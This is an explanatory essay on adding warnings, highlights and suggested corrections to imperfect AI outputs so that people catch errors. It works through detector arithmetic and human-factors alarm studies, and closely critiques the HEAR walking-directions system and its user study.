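# Adding a second channel to an imperfect AI system: warnings, corrections and explanations that help people catch its errors

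## What a second channel is and when it can help

A second channel is information that accompanies an AI system's output and helps a person keep the system's errors from doing damage. The system, called the generator, produces the translation, image description, transcript or program code that the person wants to use, and it is occasionally wrong. A second channel leaves the generator unchanged and adds a warning, a marked word, another candidate answer or a source to look up. The aim is for the person and the generator together to make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Well before language models existed, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were asking when this succeeds for cockpit alarms, radar alerts and storm warnings.

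Suppose a cook photographs her grandmother's handwritten recipe card for a cake, and an app converts it to typed text. The app misreads "tsp" and writes "2 tablespoons of salt". Without a second channel, that line looks like every other line. A second channel might underline "tablespoons" in orange, so that the cook thinks about how a cake with that much salt would taste and checks the card.

People talking face to face do much of this for each other. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites earlier research showing that speakers start to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and that they do so less readily when they know the other party is artificial. This gives designers some reason to build systems that prompt people to make these repairs.

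The orange underline comes from a detector, a model or procedure that judges whether an output, or part of it, is wrong. Most detectors compute a score and flag when it reaches a threshold. A detector's hit rate ("recall" in machine-learning papers) is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Users experience precision, the share of flags that mark real errors, rather than either of these rates. Precision depends on how often the generator errs as well as on the detector. Papers often combine precision and hit rate into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). Some detectors show the user a stated confidence, such as "70% sure", instead of a flag. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If it is good, about 70% of the outputs marked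 70% are right. A hallucination is an error in which part of an output does not match the source or scene it should describe, such as an ingredient that appears nowhere on the card.

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which is harder, since a person can avoid overreliance by rejecting everything. A person and an AI reach complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. In a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, the average pair did not reach it. A weak result can come from a weak detector or from the idea of a second channel itself. To find out which, researchers sometimes add an oracle condition, an arm of the experiment in which people write the flags or corrections, to show what a near-perfect detector would achieve.

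### What a channel can carry

The simplest second channel gives one warning about the whole output, such as "this recipe may contain a misread word". It needs only one score per output, but the cook still has to find the misread word and may read forty lines without noticing it.

An underline also shows where the error is, so the reader doesn't have to search for it. But a reader who looks hard at the marked words has less attention for the rest, so an error that the detector missed may slip through more easily than it would have on an unmarked page.

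The app can also suggest a correction by printing "teaspoons?" beside the doubtful word, which gives the cook a specific change to accept or reject. HEAR, a research system for walking directions, also suggests corrections for doubtful phrases. But the suggestion comes from a machine too, so it can also be wrong, and a bad suggestion looks as plausible as a good one.

Alternative outputs make no such claim. The app might list its three most likely readings, or show the readings of three different apps side by side, and any disagreement serves as a warning. If all three apps misread the same smudge in the same way, the cook sees that they agree and wrongly assumes the reading is correct.

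Finally, the second channel can give the cook evidence to check, such as a strip of the photograph next to each typed line. This requires no error detector, because the app doesn't have to judge whether the line is correct. The strip helps only if the cook can read the handwriting better than the app can and bothers to look.

Designers freely combine flags, corrections, alternatives and evidence. A flag alone only helps a person decide where to look, while the other forms can also help her reach a better answer.

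### Why not correct the error silently?

An app that can tell that "tablespoons" is doubtful could print "teaspoons" instead of warning the cook. That is the better design when the detector and the replacement are both close to certain, as when a spelling checker changes "teh" to "the".

Usually, though, the detector's verdict is also a guess. Suppose half of its flags fall on words that the app read correctly. If the app replaces every flagged word, it introduces one error for each misread word it replaces. Even if it corrected every flagged misreading, the page would have as many errors as before, and if it missed any, the page would have more. A cook who gets the same flags can check the flagged words and leave the correct ones alone.

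She may also have information that the app lacks. She knows that the recipe is for a cake, not a brine, that her grandmother's sevens look like ones, and that the card has a crease where the photograph shows a line. None of this is in the image, so the app cannot recover it by processing the image further.

Language models also need outside feedback to correct themselves, according to earlier work cited in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that pairs a tiny model on a watch or other small device with a large model in the cloud. The tiny model immediately writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and the large model continues the sentence. Sometimes the opening is wrong and the user has already read it, so the team designed three ways to recover: a line that starts with "Correction:", a short bridging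 sentence that steers away from the mistake, and a joke. Fifteen participants strongly preferred the bridge and the joke to the open correction.

That result only describes what a small group of readers preferred. It doesn't establish whether the smoother versions left them better informed. A cook who prefers a recipe without orange underlining may still add too much salt. Cheng and colleagues keep the open correction as the default and recommend it where the stakes are high.

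### When a warning pays

A simple numerical model gives a first answer to how good a detector has to be. Its figures are invented to show the mechanism.

Let the generator be right with probability *a* and wrong with probability *e* = 1 − *a*. The detector has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*. The person redoes every flagged item, is right with probability *q*, and accepts everything else unread. Then a share *e·h* of all outputs are errors that the detector catches, and the person repairs a fraction *q* of them. A share *a·f* are good outputs that the detector flags by mistake, and the person spoils a fraction 1 − *q* of those. So:

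joint accuracy = *a* + *e·h·q* − *a·f·*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and a detector has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and the detector flags 120 of these. It also flags 120 of the 800 good ones. Among the flagged outputs, the person repairs 90 bad ones and spoils 30 good ones, which leaves 860 right. The combined accuracy is 86%, higher than the generator's 80%, even though the person is less accurate than the generator and the detector is mediocre.

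Now keep the person and the detector and improve the generator. Per 1,000 outputs:

| Generator's accuracy | Outputs flagged | Precision | Errors repaired | Good outputs spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 240 | 50% | 90 | 30 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 195 | 31% | 45 | 34 | 0.911 |
| 0.923 | 185 | 25% | 35 | 35 | 0.923 |
| 0.98 | 159 | 7.5% | 9 | 37 | 0.952 |

With a generator that is right 98% of the time, the same channel lowers joint accuracy to about 0.952, almost three points below what the person would get by ignoring every flag. The detector is unchanged, but there are very few errors left to find and many good outputs to flag by mistake, so precision falls from 50% to about 7.5%. Statisticians call the share of errors in the whole stream the base rate, and neglecting it makes it easy to misjudge a detector. A developer who tests this one on a collection in which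 half of the outputs are wrong will measure a precision of 80% and may conclude that it works well.

The gain divided by the share of outputs that the detector flags equals precision + *q* − 1, so the warning helps when precision exceeds 1 − *q*, the person's own error rate. For someone who is wrong a quarter of the time, a flag is worth acting on if more than a quarter of flags mark real errors. With this detector, this holds only until the generator's accuracy reaches about 0.923. An expert who is wrong on one item in fifty can benefit from a far less precise detector.

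A designer with a very good generator can raise the detector's threshold. If a stricter setting cut the hit rate to 0.3 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01, precision would recover to 38% and the pair would reach 0.982, a gain of only a fifth of a percentage point, while the detector would miss 70% of the errors. Tornado warnings in the United States show the same trade-off. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, note that since 2012 the share of false warnings has fallen, but forecasters also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

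A noisy channel can also be worth having when the errors people repair are more harmful than the ones they introduce. At a generator accuracy of 0.98, the person repairs 9 errors and introduces about 37, so the warning is still worth having if each repaired error would have done more than about four times the harm of an introduced one. The formula as written counts all errors equally, even though a missed allergy is more harmful than a needlessly reworded greeting.

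It makes other assumptions, some of which make the channel look better than it would be in practice. It assumes that the person acts on every flag, however many she has already seen, and that redoing an item takes no time. It assumes she is equally good at the items the generator gets right and the ones it gets wrong. It also assumes she checks nothing without a flag, which is false of the cook, who would read the recipe anyway and might notice the problem with the salt without help. If people would have caught some errors on their own, the fair comparison is with that higher starting point, and a channel that leads them to skip the unflagged parts also loses some of those catches.

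### When person and machine make the same mistakes

The first assumption to question is that the two channels fail independently. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, give an optimistic example in which a task fails 5% of the time and the attempt to recover also fails 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 0.25%. They connect this with the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when all the holes line up. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the positions of the second layer's holes are independent of the first's. If whatever defeats the first attempt also defeats half of the recoveries, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, ten times as high.

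People and generators are likely to fail on the same items. The smudged word is hard for both the app and the cook because it is smudged. In the earlier example, the generator is right 80% of the time. If the person is right on only 35% of the items it gets wrong and on 85% of the others, her overall accuracy is still 75%, so a test of the person alone would show no difference. But the pair's accuracy drops from 0.86 to 0.824, which removes more than half of the gain over the generator alone. With a perfect detector, which flags every error and raises no false alarms, the pair would reach 0.95 in the independent case but only 0.87 here, because the person cannot fix most of the errors even when she knows where they are.

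The opposite pattern is just as possible. If the person is right on 95% of the generator's errors and 70% of the rest, again 75% overall, the pair reaches 0.878. For example, any cook would notice that two tablespoons of salt is wrong for a cake, but a program that matches pen strokes to letters would not flag it. So a designer needs to know the person's accuracy on the generator's errors. Where it is low, a better detector helps less, and the channel has to provide something that raises it, such as a correction or the source itself.

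### How people respond to imperfect alarms

Human-factors researchers have looked for a break-even point by experiment. The best-known figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the synthesis compared people working with and without an automated diagnostic aid in 35 pairs of conditions. The users could always see the raw data, and they knew from training or instructions that the aid could err. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. They then fitted a line of this score against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of its verdicts, both alarms and silences, that were correct. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with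 a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below 0.70, an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

Rein and colleagues redid the work with stricter rules. They dropped studies without a proper unaided baseline, added three new ones, and replaced the coarse score with an effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of the data's spread). From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they got a crossover at 0.65, close to the older figure. The interval around it ran from 0.39 to 0.72, too wide for the number to be much use as a design rule. Only two of the 12 studies contained any negative effects, and without them there would be no crossover to compute. Both came from one research group and used very similar tasks.

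Even a firm threshold of this kind would be the wrong test for most second channels. Reliability counts every correct silence as a success, so a detector can score well simply because the generator is rarely wrong. In the worked example above, the detector's reliability is 0.80 when the generator is right 80% of the time and the channel helps. It rises to about 0.85 when the generator is right 98% of the time and the channel hurts. Both values exceed 0.70. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they evaluated a tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The tool exceeded their criterion when they included a generous count of aircraft pairs it had rightly left alone, but fell short when they included none.

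Precision did not predict benefit better in the twelve studies, although the arithmetic above implies that it should. The correlation between precision and effect size was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Two entries in the data suggest why. In a visual search task, an aid with a precision of only 23% gave large benefits, with effect sizes of 1.02 and 1.84. In a simulated flight task, an aid with a precision of 56% did great harm, with effect sizes below −2. Someone searching a picture for a target can see at a glance whether it is at the marked spot, so *q* is close to 1 and the aid can help at almost any precision. The flight task, by contrast, shows a kind of harm that the formula leaves out.

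In that experiment, as reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also reading a gauge and comparing it with a permitted range. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left that range (a failure), and the student had to press a key. One group worked unaided, and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials, and each alarm made only one kind of error. The first caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The second never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

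The false alarms did more damage than the missed failures. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students told failures from normal readings with *d′*, a scale on which 0 is guessing. Unaided students scored 3.03 and reacted in 0.82 seconds. Students whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61 and took 0.88 seconds, results that did not differ reliably from the unaided group's. Students whose alarm gave false alarms scored 2.04 and took 1.91 seconds, clearly worse than with no alarm. They went along with 35% of the false alarms, while students whose alarm missed failures went along with its silence only 5% of the time.

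Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, relaxing when it does not. In this experiment, false alarms seemed to weaken reliance, though one might expect them to weaken only compliance and misses to weaken reliance. Students whose alarm never missed a failure had good reason to ignore the gauge when the alarm was silent, but they kept checking it, and their joystick work in those periods was worse than that of unaided students. Dixon and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that false alarms are so conspicuous that people come to see the whole device as error-prone. The groups had only about eight students each, and the gauge was hard to read by design, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a badly placed flag can make a reader do worse on the parts of the page that carry no flag.

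People don't act on every flag, although the formula assumes they do. Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to follow alarms without checking as precision rose (a regression slope of 0.74), and more likely to trust silence as silence became more trustworthy (0.89). This adjustment is sensible but far from perfect, and people can rely on an aid too much or too little. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below about 0.75, when they would do better to ignore it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants relied too little on an aid with a *d′* of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if signals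 and non-signals are equally common. Although the aid also gave its degree of certainty, their results came close to those of the least efficient way of combining two opinions that the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better.

### The "cry wolf" effect

If false alarms come often enough, people may stop responding to the true ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, which had repeated false evacuation alarms. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody followed. One resident said that at the next alarm she would first wait and try to find out whether it was real.

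LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, produced the effect in the laboratory. The 354 participants (a figure from InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*) decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. For one group, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). For another, 38 of 56 were (68%). According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the second group followed the advice less, trusted it less and made decisions that cost more. The effect was moderate, but so was the difference in the aid's precision, which was 36% for the first group and 32% for the second. Lim and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, a lower share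 of false alarms did not significantly increase compliance.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared regions using casualty records from 1986 onward. They found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common, after allowing for how frequent and strong the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a weather forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, as having no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. But when Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the Southeast and matched their answers to county records, the real share of false alarms predicted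 neither what people believed about that share nor whether they took shelter. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Casualty records are stronger evidence than people's own reports of what they did in a storm, but the regions may differ in other ways that affect casualties. The safest reading may be that most people receive too few tornado warnings to learn how often they are false.

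Air traffic controllers get many false or unnecessary alerts, so if repetition alone made people ignore true alerts or respond to them late, it should show among controllers. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of the collision alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings in American en route centres were nuisances. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 495 collision alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers had often already turned an aircraft before the alert sounded.

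A more extreme case comes from West Africa. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 collision alerts from eleven months of traffic and found that 313 were false, mostly because the software had mistaken one aircraft for two. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73% said they still analysed each alert before acknowledging it, while 27% simply suppressed them. Nearly three quarters reported a heavier workload. No accident followed, but two true alerts are far too few to show that suppressing them is safe.

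Unlike the people of Carnation, controllers can see the traffic. They have the raw data, the training to read it, and other alerts that work, so a false alarm makes extra work for them but seldom misleads them. Someone who cannot see the danger can judge an alarm only by its record. Most users of generated text fall between these two cases. A cook can look at the card, but a patient reading a translation from a language she does not speak cannot check it against the original.

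Some of the distrust is also reasonable. With the generator that is right 98% of the time, a user who learns to ignore the flags raises the pair's accuracy from 95.2% back to 98%. The habit becomes harmful if the user keeps ignoring flags after they become more reliable, for instance because the developer improves the detector or moves it to a harder kind of text where half of the flags mark real errors. Telling people how often a flag is right might help them adjust sooner. In a laboratory task run by Schuler, participants who had this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

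## Walking directions with likely errors marked and corrections offered

HEAR (Hallucination Detection and Remedy) is a research system that highlights doubtful phrases in machine-written walking directions and suggests replacements. Zhao, Khanh and Daumé III (2024), in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, tested it on 80 people who followed such directions through photographed homes on a computer screen. Some participants saw no highlights, some saw highlights alone, and some saw highlights with suggested corrections. In two further "oracle" conditions, the researchers chose the highlights and corrections themselves.

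A walker who takes a wrong turn at the first door gets little use from the directions that follow, even if they are all correct. But the walker can look around and notice that something has gone wrong, for example when the next sentence mentions a kitchen and the only room in sight is a bathroom.

### The generator and its errors

The generator is a version of T5, a language model from 2020. It takes a route, in the form of panoramic photographs and the moves between them, and writes directions for it. It learned from Room-to-Room, a collection that pairs routes with human-written directions. The routes run through Matterport3D, a simulator made from photographs of real homes, in which the user jumps from one camera position to the next.

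Zhao and colleagues inspected 40 of the generator's instructions and found hallucinations in 27 of them (67.5%). Of the phrases naming objects or directions, 20.9% were wrong. This is close to the 20% error rate in the first row of the opening section's table, where even a mediocre detector is worth having.

They distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination is a phrase that needs replacing, such as "on the right" for a door that is on the left. An extrinsic hallucination is a phrase that needs deleting because nothing on the route corresponds to it. This generator typically produces extrinsic hallucinations by repeating itself. If it writes "walk into the hallway and turn left" twice, a walker who follows the directions exactly makes one turn too many.

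### Detecting a doubtful phrase

*Hallucination Detection for Grounded Instruction Generation* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé III, 2023) describes a detector that judged single words, which HEAR adapts to judge phrases. A grammar tool and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, first pick out the phrases to check. The detector then takes the photographs of the route and the whole instruction, with a marker on either side of one phrase. One neural network processes the text and another the images. The detector combines their results into a score and converts it into a probability that the marked phrase is a hallucination. It repeats this for each phrase and flags those whose probability exceeds a threshold.

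The detector is a fine-tuned version of Airbert, a model trained on 1.4 million images and 700,000 captions from Airbnb listings. Without this earlier training, the 2023 detector's F1 was 8.4 points lower.

Fine-tuning requires examples of wrong phrases. Zhao and colleagues needed 30 minutes to mark the errors in ten instructions, and estimated that paying people to mark the whole training set would cost about $9,000. Instead, they created errors by altering human-written instructions. For HEAR, they replaced a room with another from a list, or an object with another from the same instruction. They had GPT-3.5-turbo change directions so that a walker would go a different way. To imitate extrinsic hallucinations, they inserted a sentence from the same instruction or from another one.

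The detector trains on pairs of instructions for the same route. The marked phrase is right in one ("walk down one flight of stairs") and wrong in the other ("walk up one flight of stairs"), and training pushes their scores apart. Both instructions can contain errors elsewhere, as the generator's real output often does, so the detector has to judge the marked phrase itself rather than the instruction's overall quality.

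Invented errors may be easier to detect than real ones, because a room picked from a list may look nothing like the room in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues also trained a variant on subtler errors, choosing false rooms from the same home and false objects from those visible along the route. That variant detected real errors slightly better.

### Ranking the corrections

HEAR compiles a few plausible corrections for each flagged phrase, always including deletion. For directions, GPT-4 lists the alternatives, such as "turn left" and "go straight" for "turn right". A second classifier, with the same design as the detector, estimates whether to replace or delete the phrase. It was trained on pairs in which both marked phrases were hallucinations, one intrinsic (needing replacement) and one extrinsic (needing deletion).

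HEAR then scores each candidate. Let *p* be the second classifier's probability that the phrase needs replacing, and let *u* be the detector's probability that the new phrase would itself be a hallucination. Deletion scores 1 − *p*. For a replacement, the formula printed in the paper is *p* × *u*, which rewards replacements for being likely errors. This cannot be what Zhao and colleagues meant, because they describe the second term as a measure of how good the replacement is. The evident intention is:

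score of a replacement = *p* × (1 − *u*)

Suppose HEAR has flagged "turn right", *p* is 0.8, and *u* is 0.1 for "turn left" and 0.6 for "turn around". The intended formula scores "turn left" at 0.72, "turn around" at 0.32 and deletion at 0.20. The printed formula scores "turn around" at 0.48, deletion at 0.20 and "turn left" at 0.08, so it ranks the best candidate last.

The paper's appendix supports this reading, since it describes a simpler, single-model variant of HEAR that scores a correction by 1 minus the probability that it is a hallucination. The 2023 detector's raw score was high for correct text, and Zhao and colleagues subtracted the converted score from 1 to get the probability of a hallucination. If HEAR's raw score is also high for correct text, the printed product may be the right calculation with one term mislabeled. Zhao and colleagues have published the code, including a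 separate script that merges the two models' outputs, so anyone can check which version they ran.

Even the intended formula somewhat favours deletion. A replacement needs two high probabilities to score well, while a deletion needs only one, so deletion ranks first or ties whenever *p* is 0.5 or less, however good the replacement is. This matters less because the walker sees several options, not just the top one.

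### What the walker sees

The walker sees the instruction with at most three phrases highlighted in orange. The interface shows no probabilities, so a phrase that barely crossed the threshold looks the same as one the detector scored as almost certainly wrong. Suggested corrections appear only when the walker clicks on a highlight, in a menu that also lists the original phrase and "None of the above".

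The limit of three highlights would usually be enough to cover all the errors in an instruction, if the detector put them in the right places. The 75 test routes yielded 625 phrases to check, or about eight per instruction. At the error rate in the sample of 40, fewer than two of those eight would be wrong on average.

### How often HEAR is right

On the test routes, the detector's F1 was 66.5, compared with 43.8 for random guessing. The right correction was among the top three suggestions 70.6% of the time.

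HEAR's F1 of 66.5 is a macro average, the mean of one F1 for finding wrong phrases and another for recognising right ones. Most phrases are right, so the second is normally much higher and raises the mean. The 2023 paper reports the F1 for errors alone, which was 44.9 for the word-level detector, with a precision of 42.3% and a hit rate of 47.8%. If between 13% and 21% of the words were wrong, which seems likely, that detector would have had a macro average of about 65 to 68, so HEAR is probably not much better. As a rough guide, fewer than half of HEAR's highlights mark real errors, and about half of the errors go unmarked. By the formula in the opening section, highlights with a precision of 42% help only people who get the flagged phrases right at least 58% of the time.

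The 70.6% is also less impressive because the lists of candidates are short, so three random picks contain the right correction 50.4% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the system on a separate development set and chose the one with the best average of the two measures. This is the proper procedure, but by bad luck the chosen version, which people used in the experiment, had the worst average of the three on the test set. Its success at including the right correction fell from 88.4% on the development set to 70.6% on the test set, where the other two versions reached 78.7% and 86.2%. A slightly different system might have helped people more. Swings of this size also suggest that the test sets contain too few errors to rank such systems reliably.

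The detector was tested on new routes through homes that also appear in its training data. Zhao and colleagues note this overlap for their 75 evaluation routes, and HEAR's tests used the same routes. Someone who wants directions is usually in an unfamiliar building, and the detector could well do worse in buildings that weren't in its training data.

### When the highlight was right and when it was wrong

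One instruction directed walkers to go through an open door and turn right, although the route went left. HEAR highlighted "turn right" and offered "turn left" and "turn around" in the menu. Participants who had the menu turned left and reached the goal. Others, who saw the same highlight but had no menu of alternatives, turned right anyway.

The suggestions don't always have to be right. In another home, HEAR correctly flagged "turn right" after a sofa and suggested changing it to "turn left" or deleting it. The actual route went straight on, which was not in the menu, though deleting the phrase comes close. The highlight was enough for the walker to go straight on and succeed, because they could see a hallway ahead and the next sentence of the directions mentioned one.

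The most instructive failure also begins at a sofa. The instruction told the walker to stop in front of the TV, but the correct landmark was the bed. HEAR marked the correct phrase "in front of" as a likely error and left "the tv" unmarked. The menu offered "next to" and "away from" as replacements. Both kept the TV as the landmark, which made it look more certain than it had in the plain instruction. Because the highlight was on the wrong phrase, no suggested correction could fix the error, and the walker ended up in the wrong place.

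Failures like this are probably not rare. The 2023 detector caught 56.4% of wrong directions but only 31.6% of wrong objects, possibly because the objects in its training data were not varied enough. One of its reported failures also involved a TV, which was in a far corner but looked close to the stopping place because the detector has no depth information. Directions often use an object to mark where a route ends, so an undetected object error can leave a walker in the wrong room after a series of correct turns.

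### What happened in the user study

Zhao and colleagues picked 18 of the test routes and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each route, five people used each of the five systems, which makes 90 walks per system. Nobody walked the same route twice. A walk succeeded if it ended within 3 metres of the goal. Even the participants without a second channel were told that the instructions might be imperfect, so the baseline included a general warning.

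| What the walker had | Successes in 90 walks | Success rate | Mean distance from goal | Presses of the Check button | Confidence in path (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning only | 62 | 68.9% | 6.6 m | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| HEAR's highlights | 68 | 75.6% | 4.7 m | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| HEAR's highlights and suggestions | 70 | 77.8% | 4.6 m | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Oracle highlights | 73 | 81.1% | 3.4 m | 3.5 | 3.8 |
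| Oracle highlights and corrections | 79 | 87.8% | 2.7 m | 3.6 | 3.8 |

People coped well with bad directions even without help. If faulty instructions were about as common in the 18 routes as in the sample of 40, at least half of the walks with a faulty instruction still reached the goal, which left HEAR less room to help.

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues claim a 13% increase in success rate and a 29% reduction in distance from the goal. The 13% is a relative increase. The success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points, or 8 more successes in 90 walks. The reduction in distance mostly reflects those same extra successes. Successful walkers end within 3 metres of the goal, so the failures account for most of the mean distance. If successful walkers stopped 1 metre away on average, the failures ended about 19 metres away with the general warning and 17 metres away with HEAR. Turning eight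 failures into successes would then account for about 1.6 metres of the 2.0-metre reduction.

Eight more successes could easily be luck. The paper's confidence intervals for HEAR and the general warning overlap, even though they are 85% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. If the walks were all independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of about 22. This interval is only approximate, because the same 18 routes recur in every arm and each participant walked several of them. A similar experiment would need about 380 walks per system, four times as many as this one had, for a good chance of confirming a true difference of 8.9 points.

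Only the oracle arms did significantly better than the general warning at navigation. Oracle highlights with corrections passed the strict threshold that Zhao and colleagues set to account for multiple comparisons (*p* < 0.004), while oracle highlights alone passed only the ordinary one (*p* < 0.05). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that accurate highlights and corrections help people, and weaker evidence that HEAR's do. The results do fall in the expected order, with HEAR about halfway between the general warning and the full oracle, which is some evidence that HEAR helped. A reader who already thought that second channels work should probably believe that it helped a little.

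The benefit of the suggestions is harder to judge. Adding them to HEAR's highlights produced two more successes, which Zhao and colleagues call a further improvement. Adding corrections to the oracle highlights produced six more, which they call no obvious improvement, and they conclude that suggestions matter less when the highlights are perfect. But they also credit HEAR's highlights with six more successes than the general warning. Any difference in the table is in the opposite direction from their conclusion, since the corrections helped more when they were right. An oracle menu contained only the original phrase and the right correction, so anyone who trusted the highlight could tell which was right.

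Participants' confidence that they had followed the intended path rose from 3.8 to 4.2 with the full HEAR system, the only significant difference in the ratings. Mental effort hardly changed, although participants with suggestions also had to use the menus to correct the instruction. Zhao and colleagues emphasise on their project page that the gain came without additional cognitive burden. However, higher success did not always come with higher confidence. Participants with oracle highlights and corrections succeeded most often but were no more confident, at 3.8, than those with only the general warning. The paper does not separate the ratings of successful and unsuccessful walks, so it is unclear whether HEAR made people more confident only when they were right or also when they had ended up in the wrong place.

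Zhao and colleagues contrast their result with a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations did not lead people and AI together to do better than either alone. HEAR's experiment doesn't test this, because it has no arm in which the person or the AI works alone. It addresses a more practical question by comparing people who have imperfect directions with people who have the same directions and a second channel.

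### The Check button

The simulator had a "Check" button that showed participants whether they had reached the goal. They could press it as often as they liked, and those with the full HEAR system pressed it most, 4.1 times per walk compared with 2.9 for those with the general warning. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as persistence, suggesting that people soon give up when they have no idea where the error is but are willing to keep trying when they have a few options.

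That seems plausible, but the button also makes suggestions more valuable than they would be in a real building. A participant could follow "turn left", press Check, learn that this was wrong, go back and try "go straight". The menu therefore only has to contain the right answer, whereas a walker without the button would have to choose it, and the 70.6% figure doesn't measure how often people can do that. The button makes highlights more useful in a similar way. One participant reported that highlights made it easier to know where to go back to, but people go back only once they know they have gone wrong.

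The button cannot explain all of the gain, because all five groups had it, and participants in the oracle groups pressed it less than HEAR's users did while succeeding more often. The comparison is fair within the simulator, but it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without the button. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat the experiment, allowing one press per walk or none.

Real walkers have to rely on what they can see. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) describes how people with low vision went outdoors with a phone app that draws outlines or coloured overlays on objects such as pavements. All of them noticed recognition errors by comparing the overlay with what they could see. One also used common sense, since a pavement should appear as a line and not as scattered pieces. Five formed theories about what caused the errors and changed how they used the app, for example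 by selecting fewer objects or holding the phone upright. These people had no button, but they had some independent evidence of whether the app had recognised an object. That evidence is not enough to confirm a route, because a walker can identify every object correctly and still be in the wrong corridor.

Walkers can sometimes tell from the destination itself whether they are in the right place, for example by reading the room number on a door. But many Room-to-Room instructions end with something like "stop in the bedroom," and in a house with four bedrooms, a walker cannot tell whether this is the right one.

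### Newer generators

HEAR's generator is weak by current standards, and a better one leaves fewer errors to flag. In *VTInstructor*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters to write directions from first-person video. They found that the shape of a route is hard to recover from video alone, so they supplied it as a ribbon along the path, an arrow with the angle of each turn and a flag at the goal. They tested the directions by giving them to a navigation program, which reached the goal 63.3% of the time with VTInstructor's directions and 61.6% with human-written ones. With directions from general-purpose models, it reached the goal 48.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-Plus and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

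The follower is a program and may do best with wording like that of its own training data, so these results don't show that machines now write directions as well as people do, or that Claude Opus 4.6 is very bad at it. *GIST* (2026), which describes another system for indoor directions, points out that a software agent's success does not directly measure how useful directions are to a person. It also cites earlier research showing that scores based on word overlap with human-written text are a poor guide. It instead used a language model to rate the directions on criteria such as clarity and the choice of landmarks, but this method doesn't involve people following the directions either.

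Human ratings of generated directions vary widely with the information the generator is given. *GoViG* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the views at the start and the goal, so the models had to guess the route between them. Twenty-one people rated the directions on a scale from 1 to 6. Those from GPT-4o averaged 3.76, those from Gemini 3.0 3.54 and those from Claude 4 Opus 3.41, while those from the researchers' own system averaged 4.85. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), 640 sets of directions averaged 5.2 on a similar scale, but these were produced using a map of the route and checked by people before they were rated.

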